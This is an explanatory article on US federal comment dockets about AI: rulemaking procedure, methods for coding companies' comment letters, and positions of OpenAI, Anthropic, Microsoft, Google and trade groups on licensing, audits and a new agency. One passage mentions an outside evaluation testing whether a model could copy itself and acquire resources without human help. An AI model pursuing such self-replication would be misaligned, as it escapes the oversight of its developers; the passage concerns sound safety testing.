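# What public comments on AI rules show about companies' safety positions

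## What a comment docket is, and the main ones on AI

A US federal agency usually has to publish a draft of a regulation and invite written comments before the regulation can become binding. The agency keeps the draft, the comments and its final decision in a public file called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov. Since 2023, several agencies have opened dockets on AI. Companies that train AI models have submitted comments, as have universities, advocacy groups, private citizens and trade associations that lobby for companies.

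These comment letters help show where AI companies stand on safety. Companies can praise responsible AI in general terms in a speech, but in a letter they often have to address specific duties, such as reporting a training run every quarter, and the government publishes the letter under the company's name. How much a letter reveals depends heavily on what the government asked. Some dockets contain a proposed rule, which is a draft of a binding regulation, but most AI dockets contain only a request for information (RFI), which asks for views and has no binding text attached.

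### How a proposed rule becomes law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure for making federal rules. Section 553, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency to first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must name the legal authority for the rule and give either the proposed rule's terms or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". The agency then accepts written data, views and arguments from anyone interested. After considering them, it publishes the binding final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

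Some of the bargaining may be over by the time the notice appears. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, agencies must send "significant" draft rules to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, before publication. That office checks the cost-benefit analysis and whether the rule fits the President's policies. Agency staff also consult outsiders while they draft, and the general public cannot take part in many of those conversations, as Levin (2025) notes in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, citing the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg. So a docket holds what a company was willing to submit for publication at a fairly late stage, which may not include everything it told the government.

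Comment periods usually last 30 to 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, allowed 30 days for its AI reporting rule. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and closed the docket to comments on 11 October.

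The Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to answer. Courts added that duty. Levin explains that for decades judges treated an unanswered objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In 2015 the Supreme Court described the duty as part of the procedure itself, writing in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

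"Significant" is vague, but a comment usually qualifies if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative or hard to find in a long document. Judges disagree beyond that. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same letter from a land conservancy about a tax regulation. One court held that the Treasury had answered the letter too briefly, and the other held that it was too general to need an answer.

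Once the rule is final, people it harms can sue. A court can vacate a rule that is "arbitrary or capricious", exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or breaks the required procedure. An agency's failure to address a comment can be enough to stop a rule temporarily, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed one air-pollution plan for 23 states, with emission controls it calculated would be cost-effective across all of them. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. EPA issued the plan anyway, with a clause keeping it in force for whichever states remained, and did not explain why the same controls would still make sense. Twelve states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions in question, then fell out of the plan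 because of other lawsuits. The Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers while their case continued. Levin reports that the dissenters could find only one comment in a voluminous file that had raised the objection, and that it did so ambiguously.

A company that comments on a proposed rule is writing partly for a future judge. Courts have treated objections as forfeited when nobody raised them with the agency properly and on time, so lawyers have a reason to include points that the company's engineers or executives may care little about. Well-funded groups can also strategically use the volume or complexity of their comments to gain control over a regulator, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture. An objection in a company's comment is good evidence that the company wanted to keep an argument available, but weaker evidence that the argument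 was its real worry.

Agencies can also skip the comment stage. The Act exempts guidance documents, military and foreign affairs functions, and matters relating to grants and contracts. It also lets an agency proceed without comment for "good cause", which courts have mostly taken to mean emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a growing use of these exceptions. It cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count, covering rules on every subject, in which about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had skipped notice and comment. The exceptions matter for AI in particular because a government that steers AI companies through guidance or the terms of its own contracts may never have to open a docket.

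### Why a final rule has to be foreseeable

An agency can change a proposed rule in response to comments, but courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, a phrase that dates from a 1974 case. Under the test in the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024), people with an interest in the rule should have been able to anticipate that the change was possible, and so to comment on it the first time. Without a limit, an agency could propose one rule and adopt another that nobody had been able to criticise. If the limit were too strict, an agency would have to propose the rule again each time it learned something from comments.

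Two cases show how far a final rule can depart from the proposed one. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a drone user challenged a Federal Aviation Administration rule on the remote identification of drones. The agency had proposed measuring the altitude of control stations by air pressure, but its final rule required GPS. The court upheld the change because the agency had asked for comments on both methods. In 2005, the same court struck down a Labor Department limit of 500 feet per minute on air speed in mines. The department had announced that it was not proposing a limit because research suggested that one would increase safety problems.

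BIS proposed quarterly reports from anyone planning a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, or acquiring a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and how much computing power should trigger the duty. Commenters could easily have foreseen a final rule with half-yearly reports or a higher threshold, but almost certainly not one that required developers to get a licence before training. BIS would have had to publish a new proposal before adopting a licensing rule, however many letters asked for one.

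The procedure therefore seems to tilt somewhat towards commenters who want fewer or lighter duties. Courts have often accepted final rules that adopt only part of a proposal, so an agency can usually trim a duty within the same docket, while adding a new kind of duty tends to need a second round of notice and comment. The original notice may have been too narrow to allow some of the changes commenters wanted, so a final rule that closely resembles the proposal does not prove that the agency ignored the comments.

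### What a request for information is worth as evidence

Almost none of this applies to an RFI. The agency publishes questions rather than a draft that a final text must build on. It does not have to answer the comments in writing, and there is normally no final rule to challenge in court. The most recent of the main AI dockets is typical. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI said only that responses "may inform" its work, which NIST (2026) described as including "voluntary guidelines".

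Supporting an idea in reply to an RFI therefore commits a company to little. It can support "independent audits" without accepting any particular auditor, deadline or penalty, and it can still oppose every detail if an agency later drafts an audit rule. Endorsing the whole BIS proposal, by contrast, would have meant agreeing to notify the bureau every quarter, answer its questions within 30 days, make corrections within 14 and provide clarifications within seven. It would also have meant agreeing to hand over the results of the company's red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and to describe how the company protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents.

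We can probably learn a little more from opposition in an RFI. A company that resists a duty nobody has drafted yet loses some goodwill and gains nothing immediately, although it may be hoping to stop the idea early. RFIs also have an advantage as evidence because their questions are open-ended, so a company's choice of topics gives some indication of its priorities.

The wording of the questions can also affect what companies say. In 2023 one Commerce Department agency asked which policies would help auditing and certification develop. In 2025 the White House asked for priorities for an AI Action Plan, whose stated aims included keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private-sector innovation. A company that sounded keen on oversight in the first docket and hostile to it in the second may have changed its mind, or it may just have answered a different question.

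Most federal AI dockets are RFIs partly because an agency can write binding rules only where Congress has given it the power, and Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Also, the agencies that have asked the most questions about AI mainly advise, measure and write guidelines. When President Biden ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to collect reports on large training runs, BIS had to rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey the industries that supply national defence. Its proposal therefore justifies safety reporting partly by the needs of military manufacturers. President Trump has since added a "ten-for-one" rule, which requires agencies to find ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one and gives them another reason to prefer guidance.

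On 24 November 2026, CAISI used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for comments on a draft document. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The center has changed its name to match and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as PBS News reported in *AP sources* (2026).) Commenters can accept or reject the draft's wording, so their letters should be more specific than replies to an RFI. The draft still covers best practices, not legal duties.

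### The five main dockets

Two of the five main US dockets belong to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA (2023) announced the response to its request on AI accountability, and it lists a second request on open weights, which are model weights that a developer publishes so that anyone can download and run the model. For the Action Plan, NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on information technology, published *Comments Received in Response to* the White House request. The agent security docket concerns AI systems that take actions on their own. Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted its filings for the Technology Policy Institute in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) gave the government's own interpretation of them in *Summary Analysis of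 Responses to the Request for Information*.

| Docket | Opened | Agency | Question asked | Comments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability (RFI) | April 2023 | NTIA | Which policies would support AI audits, assessments and certifications? | Roughly 1,447 | Policy report, March 2024 |
| Open weights (RFI) | February 2024 | NTIA | What should the government do about powerful models with widely available weights? | – | Report, July 2024, advising monitoring and no immediate restrictions |
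| Reporting requirements (proposed rule) | September 2024 | BIS | How should developers of very large models and owners of very large clusters report to the government? | – | Not yet final when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan (RFI) | February 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Which priority actions should the plan contain? | 10,068 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
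| Agent security (RFI) | January 2026 | CAISI | What security threats do AI agents face, and how can developers assess and reduce them? | Over 80 "substantive" | Summary of responses, May 2026 |

A dash means no count is given. The other counts measure slightly different things. NTIA reported the number of written comments it received. NITRD's count of 10,068 excludes duplicates and off-topic submissions. Wallsten and Lam made the agent security count themselves and included only filings they judged substantive, so the official total may well be higher.

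The totals also indicate little about industry. In 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, so frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can account for only a small fraction of the letters in a docket of thousands. Their public letters may also be incomplete, because BIS allowed companies to file a confidential version alongside the public one. NIST, by contrast, warned commenters on agent security that it would post everything relevant without redaction.

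Within those limits, the letters help answer three questions. The first is which companies support which obligations. A company can support an obligation, support it only if the agency narrows it, oppose it, or take no position, and the same company can do all four in a single letter, on different obligations. The second is whether companies take the same positions elsewhere, for example when they lobby a legislature or publish their own safety policies. The third is whether the comments change the rules.

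## How researchers collect and code comment letters, and what the letters cite

To find out which companies support which obligations, researchers must turn thousands of PDF files into countable data. They find the relevant dockets, download the letters, remove duplicates and work out who wrote each one. Then they split each letter by obligation, record its stance on each, and check whether a second coder reaches the same answer.

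*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) covers comment letters from 40 federal dockets on AI and records which sources the letters cite, but not which positions they take. It is therefore a good guide to collecting letters and to the evidence in them, but someone else would have to code the positions.

### Collecting the letters

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, including "Frontier Model" and "Open Model Weights", and got 208 results. They read the introductory text of each docket and kept those strongly related to AI that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. That left 40 dockets from 10 agencies. They required a response because it suggests that the agency took the comments seriously, but this also excludes proposals the government abandoned. The BIS docket, for example, would probably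 be excluded, even though it gave companies specific duties to comment on.

Agencies had already published most of the letters online. The team filed requests for another 146 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The team collected 13,698 comments in total and analyzed 2,664 of them.

Tran and colleagues made nearly all of that reduction by dropping comments shorter than two pages, citing earlier research that found little substance in them. This removed 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and the other 2,125 had a median length of 113 words. The filter makes sense in a study of citations, because a paragraph typed into a web form rarely cites anything. It would be riskier in a study of stances, since a company can clearly oppose a licence requirement in one page.

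The team also removed files without readable text, supplementary attachments such as news articles, and copies from mass campaigns. To find copies, they stripped the formatting from each letter and compared every pair within a docket, flagging pairs that were identical or had a text similarity above 0.90. One such pair came from two "everyday Americans," an animation artist and a small-business owner, with the same complaint about AI and copyright. The researchers checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand, and 40 of the identical ones.

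Researchers can remove duplicate letters if they only want to catalogue arguments or sources. But if ten companies each file the same text drafted by their trade association, all ten have taken a position, so researchers studying companies' stances should code the text once and keep all ten names.

Working out who wrote a letter is hard because the same company may appear as Google LLC in one docket and Google Inc. in another, or file through a subsidiary such as DeepMind. Tran and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, research each organisation and assign it a code from the government's standard list of industries. They then grouped the codes into businesses, trade associations and coalitions, universities, civil society organisations and government bodies, with individuals as a sixth group. In a test on 100 organisations, the model was right 84% of the time. The team kept only the codes for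 which the model reported high confidence, so the error rate in the final data may be lower.

The industry codes also classify an organisation by what it does, not by who funds it. A think tank funded mainly by donations from AI companies would presumably count as civil society. Anyone who wants to know whether an organisation that submitted a letter receives industry money has to look that up separately.

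### Coding a stance on each obligation

In a hypothetical letter to BIS about the bureau's reporting proposal, a cloud company first welcomes the effort to learn about large training runs. It then asks for yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. It also asks BIS to drop the demand for red-team results because a leak would help attackers. The company does not mention the deadline for answering BIS's follow-up questions.

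| Obligation in the proposal | What the invented letter says | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs every quarter | Welcomes reporting, wants it yearly | Support if narrowed |
| Hand over red-team results | Asks BIS to remove the duty | Oppose |
| Answer follow-up questions within 30 days | Nothing | No position |

A researcher who records one stance per letter would probably code this letter as supporting the docket because it opens in a friendly way. If the researcher instead coded the letter's stance on each obligation, none would be an unqualified "support". The request for yearly reports is also a bigger change than it may look, since a developer could start and finish a training run between two reports.

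The unit of coding can therefore decide the main result, and researchers have to choose it before they start reading. Fan and Yao (2026) coded individual obligations in their audit of EPA rules, while Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) coded the preferences of companies and other non-state actors on AI regulation in the European Union.

A codebook also needs rules for awkward cases. A coder could treat "report at all" and "report every quarter" as two obligations, in which case the invented letter supports the first and opposes the second. A letter can narrow a duty until it covers almost nothing, for example by backing reports only on models built for the Pentagon. One reasonable rule is to code such a letter as opposition if the narrowed duty would no longer apply to the company that wrote it. Letters about AI also often endorse a practice only if it stays voluntary. A coder who looks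 only for the word "support" will wrongly count a company that supports voluntary audits as supporting an audit obligation.

RFIs add a further problem because they contain no obligations that researchers can use to divide up a letter. The researcher has to write a list of topics instead, perhaps including licensing, outside audits and incident reporting, and most letters will skip some of them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 letters discuss audits and 15 of those support them. "75% support audits" and "15% support audits" are both defensible, so readers need to know whether the percentage is of the letters that discuss audits or of all letters. In either case, a letter that doesn't mention audits shouldn't be counted as supporting them.

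### Checking the coders against each other

Since so much depends on judgement, two people should code at least a sample of the letters independently. The simplest check is the share of passages on which they agree, but coders agree fairly often by luck when there are only a few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

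Suppose two coders label 100 passages as "support" or "not support", each uses "support" for half of them, and they agree on 85. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "support" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would have chosen "not support" another 25%, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, which here is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

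The same 85% agreement can mean much less when both coders use one label for most passages. If both had used "support" for 90% of the passages, chance agreement would be 82% (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa would fall to about 0.17. This is a danger when AI letters are coded at the level of the docket, because so many begin by welcoming the agency's work. Two coders can then agree nearly all the time without agreeing on what counts as opposition.

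A high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are right. If both coders read "we share the goals of this proposal" as support, they will agree and both be wrong. Readers can check the codes more easily if researchers publish the codebook and the sentence each code is based on.

### What the letters cite

In the citation study, four people first marked every citation in six letters, for a total of 153 passages. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 on where a citation starts and ends and 1.00 on what kind it is, though six letters is a small sample for a reliability test. The team then individually marked another 101 documents, containing 4,813 passages, as an answer key for an AI model.

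The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, with separate instructions for letters that cite by hyperlink, footnote or reference list. Tran and colleagues found that for links, its precision (the share of extracted citations that were real) was 0.80 and its recall (the share of real citations that it found) was 0.82. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 across sentences, links and footnotes.

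Those scores depend on what counts as a match. The main text gives the threshold as a similarity of at least 0.85 between the model's answer and the human one, while the appendix gives 0.75 for sentences and footnotes and 0.80 for links. Errors of this size are tolerable if the model makes them at similar rates across groups. They would distort comparisons between groups if, for example, the model handled a university's neat footnotes more accurately than a start-up's loosely formatted links.

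The team classified 26,540 citations. Just over half (14,403) pointed to websites, a category that included news stories and companies' own blog posts and technical reports. Another 5,364 pointed to research articles, 5,095 to government material and 1,678 to legal sources.

Raw counts would mislead because long letters cite more and some organisations write to many dockets. The team therefore used a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary widely, to predict the number of citations in a letter from the type of commenter and the letter's length. The model gives each organisation and docket its own baseline, so one prolific organisation or one technical docket does not skew the result. Business is the reference group, with 709 letters.

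| Commenter | Citations relative to a business letter of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 |
| Business | 1.00 | Reference |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 |

The model predicts about four citations in a typical business letter of average length, roughly nine in one from a civil society group, and nearly ten in one from a university. The differences among the four groups that cite the most are not statistically significant. Length matters about as much as the type of author, and the model estimates that doubling a letter's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4.

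The groups also cite different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did, and government commenters cited government material at more than three times the business rate. Trade associations cited about as much research as companies did but around three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing in general terms and associations making the legal case. If so, a company's own letter may omit some of the arguments made on its behalf.

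The paper's text gives 7.84 for universities' research citations and 3.33 for government bodies citing government material, while its chart gives 8.16 and 3.41. The text agrees with a regression table in the appendix, so the chart probably comes from a slightly different run, and the difference is unimportant. The same table also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, which is more puzzling. The filters may have excluded every letter in the other 14, but either way, these results seem to rest on fewer dockets than the headline figure implies.

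#### Citing one's own work, and citing preprints

Earlier research on public health consultations found that industry cited its own evidence more than others did, so Tran and colleagues expected the same here. They counted a self-citation whenever a letter cited its author's own website or a paper by someone at the same organisation. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the team found no reliable difference in self-citation between any two types of commenter.

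Thirty-eight organisations, the top 5%, produced 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Of the research papers cited in university letters, 40.3% came from the commenter's own institution, compared with 15.6% in business letters. Tran and colleagues nevertheless state in their discussion section that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", which contradicts their own figures. Preprints, papers posted online before peer review, made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research (75 of 117), compared with 38.5% for universities. This difference may just reflect how companies publish, and Tran and colleagues offer it only as a lead for further study.

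Preprints made up 41.9% of all citations to research in these dockets, and the share did not differ significantly between types of commenter after the usual adjustments. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% had later passed peer review, and some of the rest were probably too recent to have done so. AI research moves so fast that a letter citing only peer-reviewed work would often be out of date, so citing a preprint does not count much against a company.

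### Information capture

Tran and colleagues tested the theory of information capture that *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) set out for rulemaking in general.

Her argument starts from the agency's duty to consider every comment. Almost nothing in the law requires commenters to be brief or clear, so companies with large legal and technical teams can add study after study to the file and follow up with calls, meetings and petitions. Agency staff have to work through it all, and so do opposing public interest groups, which have less money and struggle to interest donors or journalists in technical details. Some of these groups give up. The agency then hears fewer challenges to the remaining material, and the rule moves towards what the better-funded commenters want.

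Wagner argues that this can happen without anyone bribing or charming an official, even when the staff are determined to resist and the companies have no plan to overwhelm them. She calls the underlying defect "filter failure" because the law does not require participants to sift what they submit. Among other remedies, she proposes that judges defer more to an agency when a rule has attracted vigorous comment from several sides.

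Tran and colleagues conclude that their regression gives little support to the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, because businesses supply less documented evidence than other commenters. They borrow two labels from the political scientist Roger Pielke, describing businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the choices towards a preferred policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options.

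The regression is a weak test of Wagner's idea. Her mechanism depends on volume, which the regression removes by comparing letters of equal length. A company that files 80 dense pages with a modest number of footnotes would look lightly sourced but could still overwhelm the staff reading them. Companies can also give technical detail without citing anything, particularly when they describe their own systems. Most AI dockets are RFIs, which lack much of the legal pressure Wagner describes, so they are not the most likely place to find information capture.

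The evidence for the "honest broker" label is even weaker. A civil society group could cite thirty varied sources and use all of them to argue for one ban. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a letter endorses and that they did not examine how each letter uses its citations. They also could not test influence, since many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

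The safer conclusion is that businesses writing about AI cite fewer outside sources for their claims, on average, than other organisations do. When a company's letter describes a duty as unworkable or costly, readers often have to rely on the company's word. The claim may be reliable, because the company knows its own operations best, but outsiders can't easily check it. "Business" here means any firm that wrote two pages or more, from chipmakers to small software vendors. Frontier developers wrote only a small part of the 709 letters, and their citation habits could differ from the average.

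### Influence that leaves no letter

Coding comment letters, however accurately, captures only what companies chose to write and file. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, used interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

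Interviewees saw a list of ways industry might influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which covers private meetings and dinners as well as formal lobbying, came up in 13. Influence through academia, often through research funding, came up in 10, and "information management", in which companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones, came up in 9. One example of information management was that OpenAI had disclosed little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models.

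Only one interviewee raised information overload, the item closest to Wagner's theory, and pointed to the many industry comments on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The experts were evidently more worried about companies telling the government too little than too much. That fits the sparse sourcing of business letters, although companies may omit footnotes for more mundane reasons. Timing probably matters too, because the BIS proposal was still months away and companies had little AI rulemaking to flood with comments.

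The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, but the counts are not very reliable because the sample is small, the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and a printed list makes some answers more likely than others. Wei and colleagues report that their coders agreed closely but give no kappa. They also note that most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

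Citing press reports, they write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If that is right, a count of supportive letters in the docket will overstate real support. The interviewees disagreed about why companies back regulation, and a "support" code would not distinguish between the motives they described. One thought that some firms sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

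Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list includes private meetings, political donations, officials who move to companies they used to oversee, and threats of economic harm to a government. It has no separate entry for comment letters, which would presumably come under lobbying. The arguments that the articles reported most often in defence of industry's conduct were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

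Their coding shows how hard this material is to classify. Two people read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label or dropped it. Another pair of coders could easily have ended up with a different dataset.

The choice of articles matters at least as much. Twenty-five came from a discussion forum where researchers had been sharing stories about regulation and industry influence, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and their frequencies cannot be used to estimate it. The list is more useful for showing what a docket leaves out.

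Researchers who read only dockets also miss testimony given at public hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses spoke for 15 hours in total.

Companies that file nothing are the hardest to classify. They may have no view, prefer a private meeting, or be leaving the job to their trade association. Some experts told Wei and colleagues that associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that the largest members may have the most say in what they argue. Assigning an association's stance to every member would be a mistake, since members often disagree. But leaving out the silent companies can also misrepresent the industry. Even if eight of the ten companies that wrote to a docket supported audits, most of the other companies in the industry could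 still oppose them.

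## Licensing, audits and a new regulator: the 2023 accountability docket

NTIA opened its docket on AI accountability on 13 April 2023 with a list of 34 questions. Most concerned evidence, such as which tests companies should run before and after releasing an AI system and what outside examiners would need to see. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency also asked about regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing" and about the federal government's proper role. Companies could therefore say whether they wanted regulation, and from whom. As with other RFIs, they risked little by answering, because NTIA (2023) promised only a report.

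Individuals wrote about 1,250 of the more than 1,440 comments, and about 175 came from organisations or people writing on behalf of one. Roughly 48% of the 175, or about 84, came from industry, including trade associations, 37% from advocacy nonprofits, and 15% from universities and other research bodies. In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue, an AI company that had also commented, counted 52 corporations and 31 industry groups, a similar total of 83.

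Twenty of those corporations called the kind of regulation under discussion "risk-based", and of these only Imbue argued against it. The phrase doesn't separate the companies very well, because a company can call its position risk-based whether it wants a licence for the strongest models or no new duties outside a few sensitive uses. The companies' answers on licences, audits and a new agency are more informative.

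### A licence before training or release

The clearest endorsement of licensing is in OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), which supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". (A foundation model learns from a large body of data and can then do many different tasks.) OpenAI suggested that developers might have to disclose the training of such models, and might need a licence to create one likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". Licence holders could have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI added that the government could also license suppliers of computing power, which would help with enforcement.

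OpenAI phrased nearly all of this as something that "could" happen, and said that many design questions remained open. It also limited the idea to future models, which seems to leave out GPT-4, which it was already selling. The fairest code for OpenAI's position is "support if narrowed".

Microsoft also backed licensing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* lists six recommendations from Microsoft's letter, including a legal framework with licences for foundation models and infrastructure providers.

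Anthropic's position is harder to code. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) does not recommend a licence, but it does recommend a confidential government registry, in which developers would enter large training runs before starting them. Anthropic suggested setting the threshold at 10^26 computational operations and having developers report details such as the model's size, the safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. Outside testers would have to attack the model before its release. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to stop deployment and notify regulators.

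A coder looking for the word "licence" would record no position. Registration differs from a licence because the government learns about the training run but cannot refuse it. The difference is much smaller at the release stage, since a developer that must pass a test before releasing a model is in nearly the same situation as one that needs a permit.

By contrast, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023), which has over 450 member companies, warned that "one-size-fits-all" mandates, including government approval before a product reaches the market, would hold back innovation. But it also praised the Food and Drug Administration, which must authorise AI medical devices before companies can market them, as perhaps the most robust model of government oversight so far. SIIA therefore objected to a general licence for AI but could accept prior approval in a particular sector.

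### Independent audits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby, opposed compulsory audits. In *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), it expressed "strong apprehensions" about any third-party audit requirement, arguing that the field still lacked research, standards and practitioners. It was more comfortable with a certificate in which a developer explains the standards it holds itself to. SIIA thought self-assessment and transparency would be enough for most systems, but listed audits among the extra measures that might suit high-risk ones.

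OpenAI wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improve. It then mostly asked questions about who should choose the auditors, how to ensure they have the right expertise and incentives, what standard they should apply, and how an audit should allow for later changes to the system. These are sensible questions, but OpenAI did not say that audits should be compulsory. It had chosen the outside testers it used on its own models.

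Anthropic gave far more detail, partly because it had tried an audit. Since November 2022 it had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether its language model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The auditors relied heavily on staff at AI companies, who knew best how to get the best performance from a model. Anthropic concluded that outside audits take a lot of a company's time and that auditors need their own engineering and research skills.

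It also argued that auditors need more access than ordinary customers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, often enables a model to do new tasks, and a criminal could fine-tune it too. An auditor who can only type questions into the finished product would miss those abilities. But an auditor who holds the model's weights could leak them or lose them to hackers. Anthropic was building an interface that would let auditors fine-tune the model without holding the weights.

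Anthropic wanted the government to build up good testers outside the AI companies and then make outside red-teaming a condition of release. It also asked policymakers not to set fixed standards yet, and to treat early testing as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise". That is in some tension with a mandatory test, because someone has to decide what counts as a pass. Anthropic's answer was a risk threshold that researchers had yet to develop.

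Press accounts of the Google and Microsoft letters are less specific. Search Engine Journal reported that Google accepted that audits could provide assurance but stressed how hard they were to carry out. Microsoft wanted wider use of impact assessments and red-teaming, building on NIST's voluntary risk framework. Neither summary includes a position on compulsory outside audits.

### A new agency

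Google asked for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which NIST would advise the regulators of each sector, "rather than a 'Department of AI'" (quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar*, 2023).

The press contrasted this with the positions of OpenAI and Microsoft. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* reported that both had called for a new national agency to enforce restrictions and issue licences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for one in May, but OpenAI did not mention a new agency in its letter and described sector-specific efforts as "a critical part" of accountability. Anyone coding the docket from news reports would probably have recorded the wrong stance for OpenAI.

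The same caution applies to Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, said in a speech on 25 May that "we would benefit from a new agency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023). Microsoft's letter was due less than three weeks later, and the published summaries of it mention licences but no agency. CMSWire reported that Microsoft wanted the government to enforce existing laws on AI applications, raise agencies' budgets and improve coordination between them.

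Anthropic suggested that NTIA could coordinate standards with NIST and left open which body should hold its registry. SIIA wanted sector agencies to choose the duties for high-risk systems, with a White House office coordinating them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to build on existing law and complained that so many federal bodies were already asking about AI that businesses struggled to keep up.

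| Commenter | Licence before training or release | Compulsory independent audits | New AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support if narrowed to future, most capable models | No position | No position |
| Microsoft | Support | | |
| Google | | | Oppose |
| Anthropic | No position | Support if narrowed: only once good outside testers exist | No position |
| Meta | | | |
| IBM | | | |
| SIIA | Oppose | Support if narrowed to high-risk systems | Oppose |
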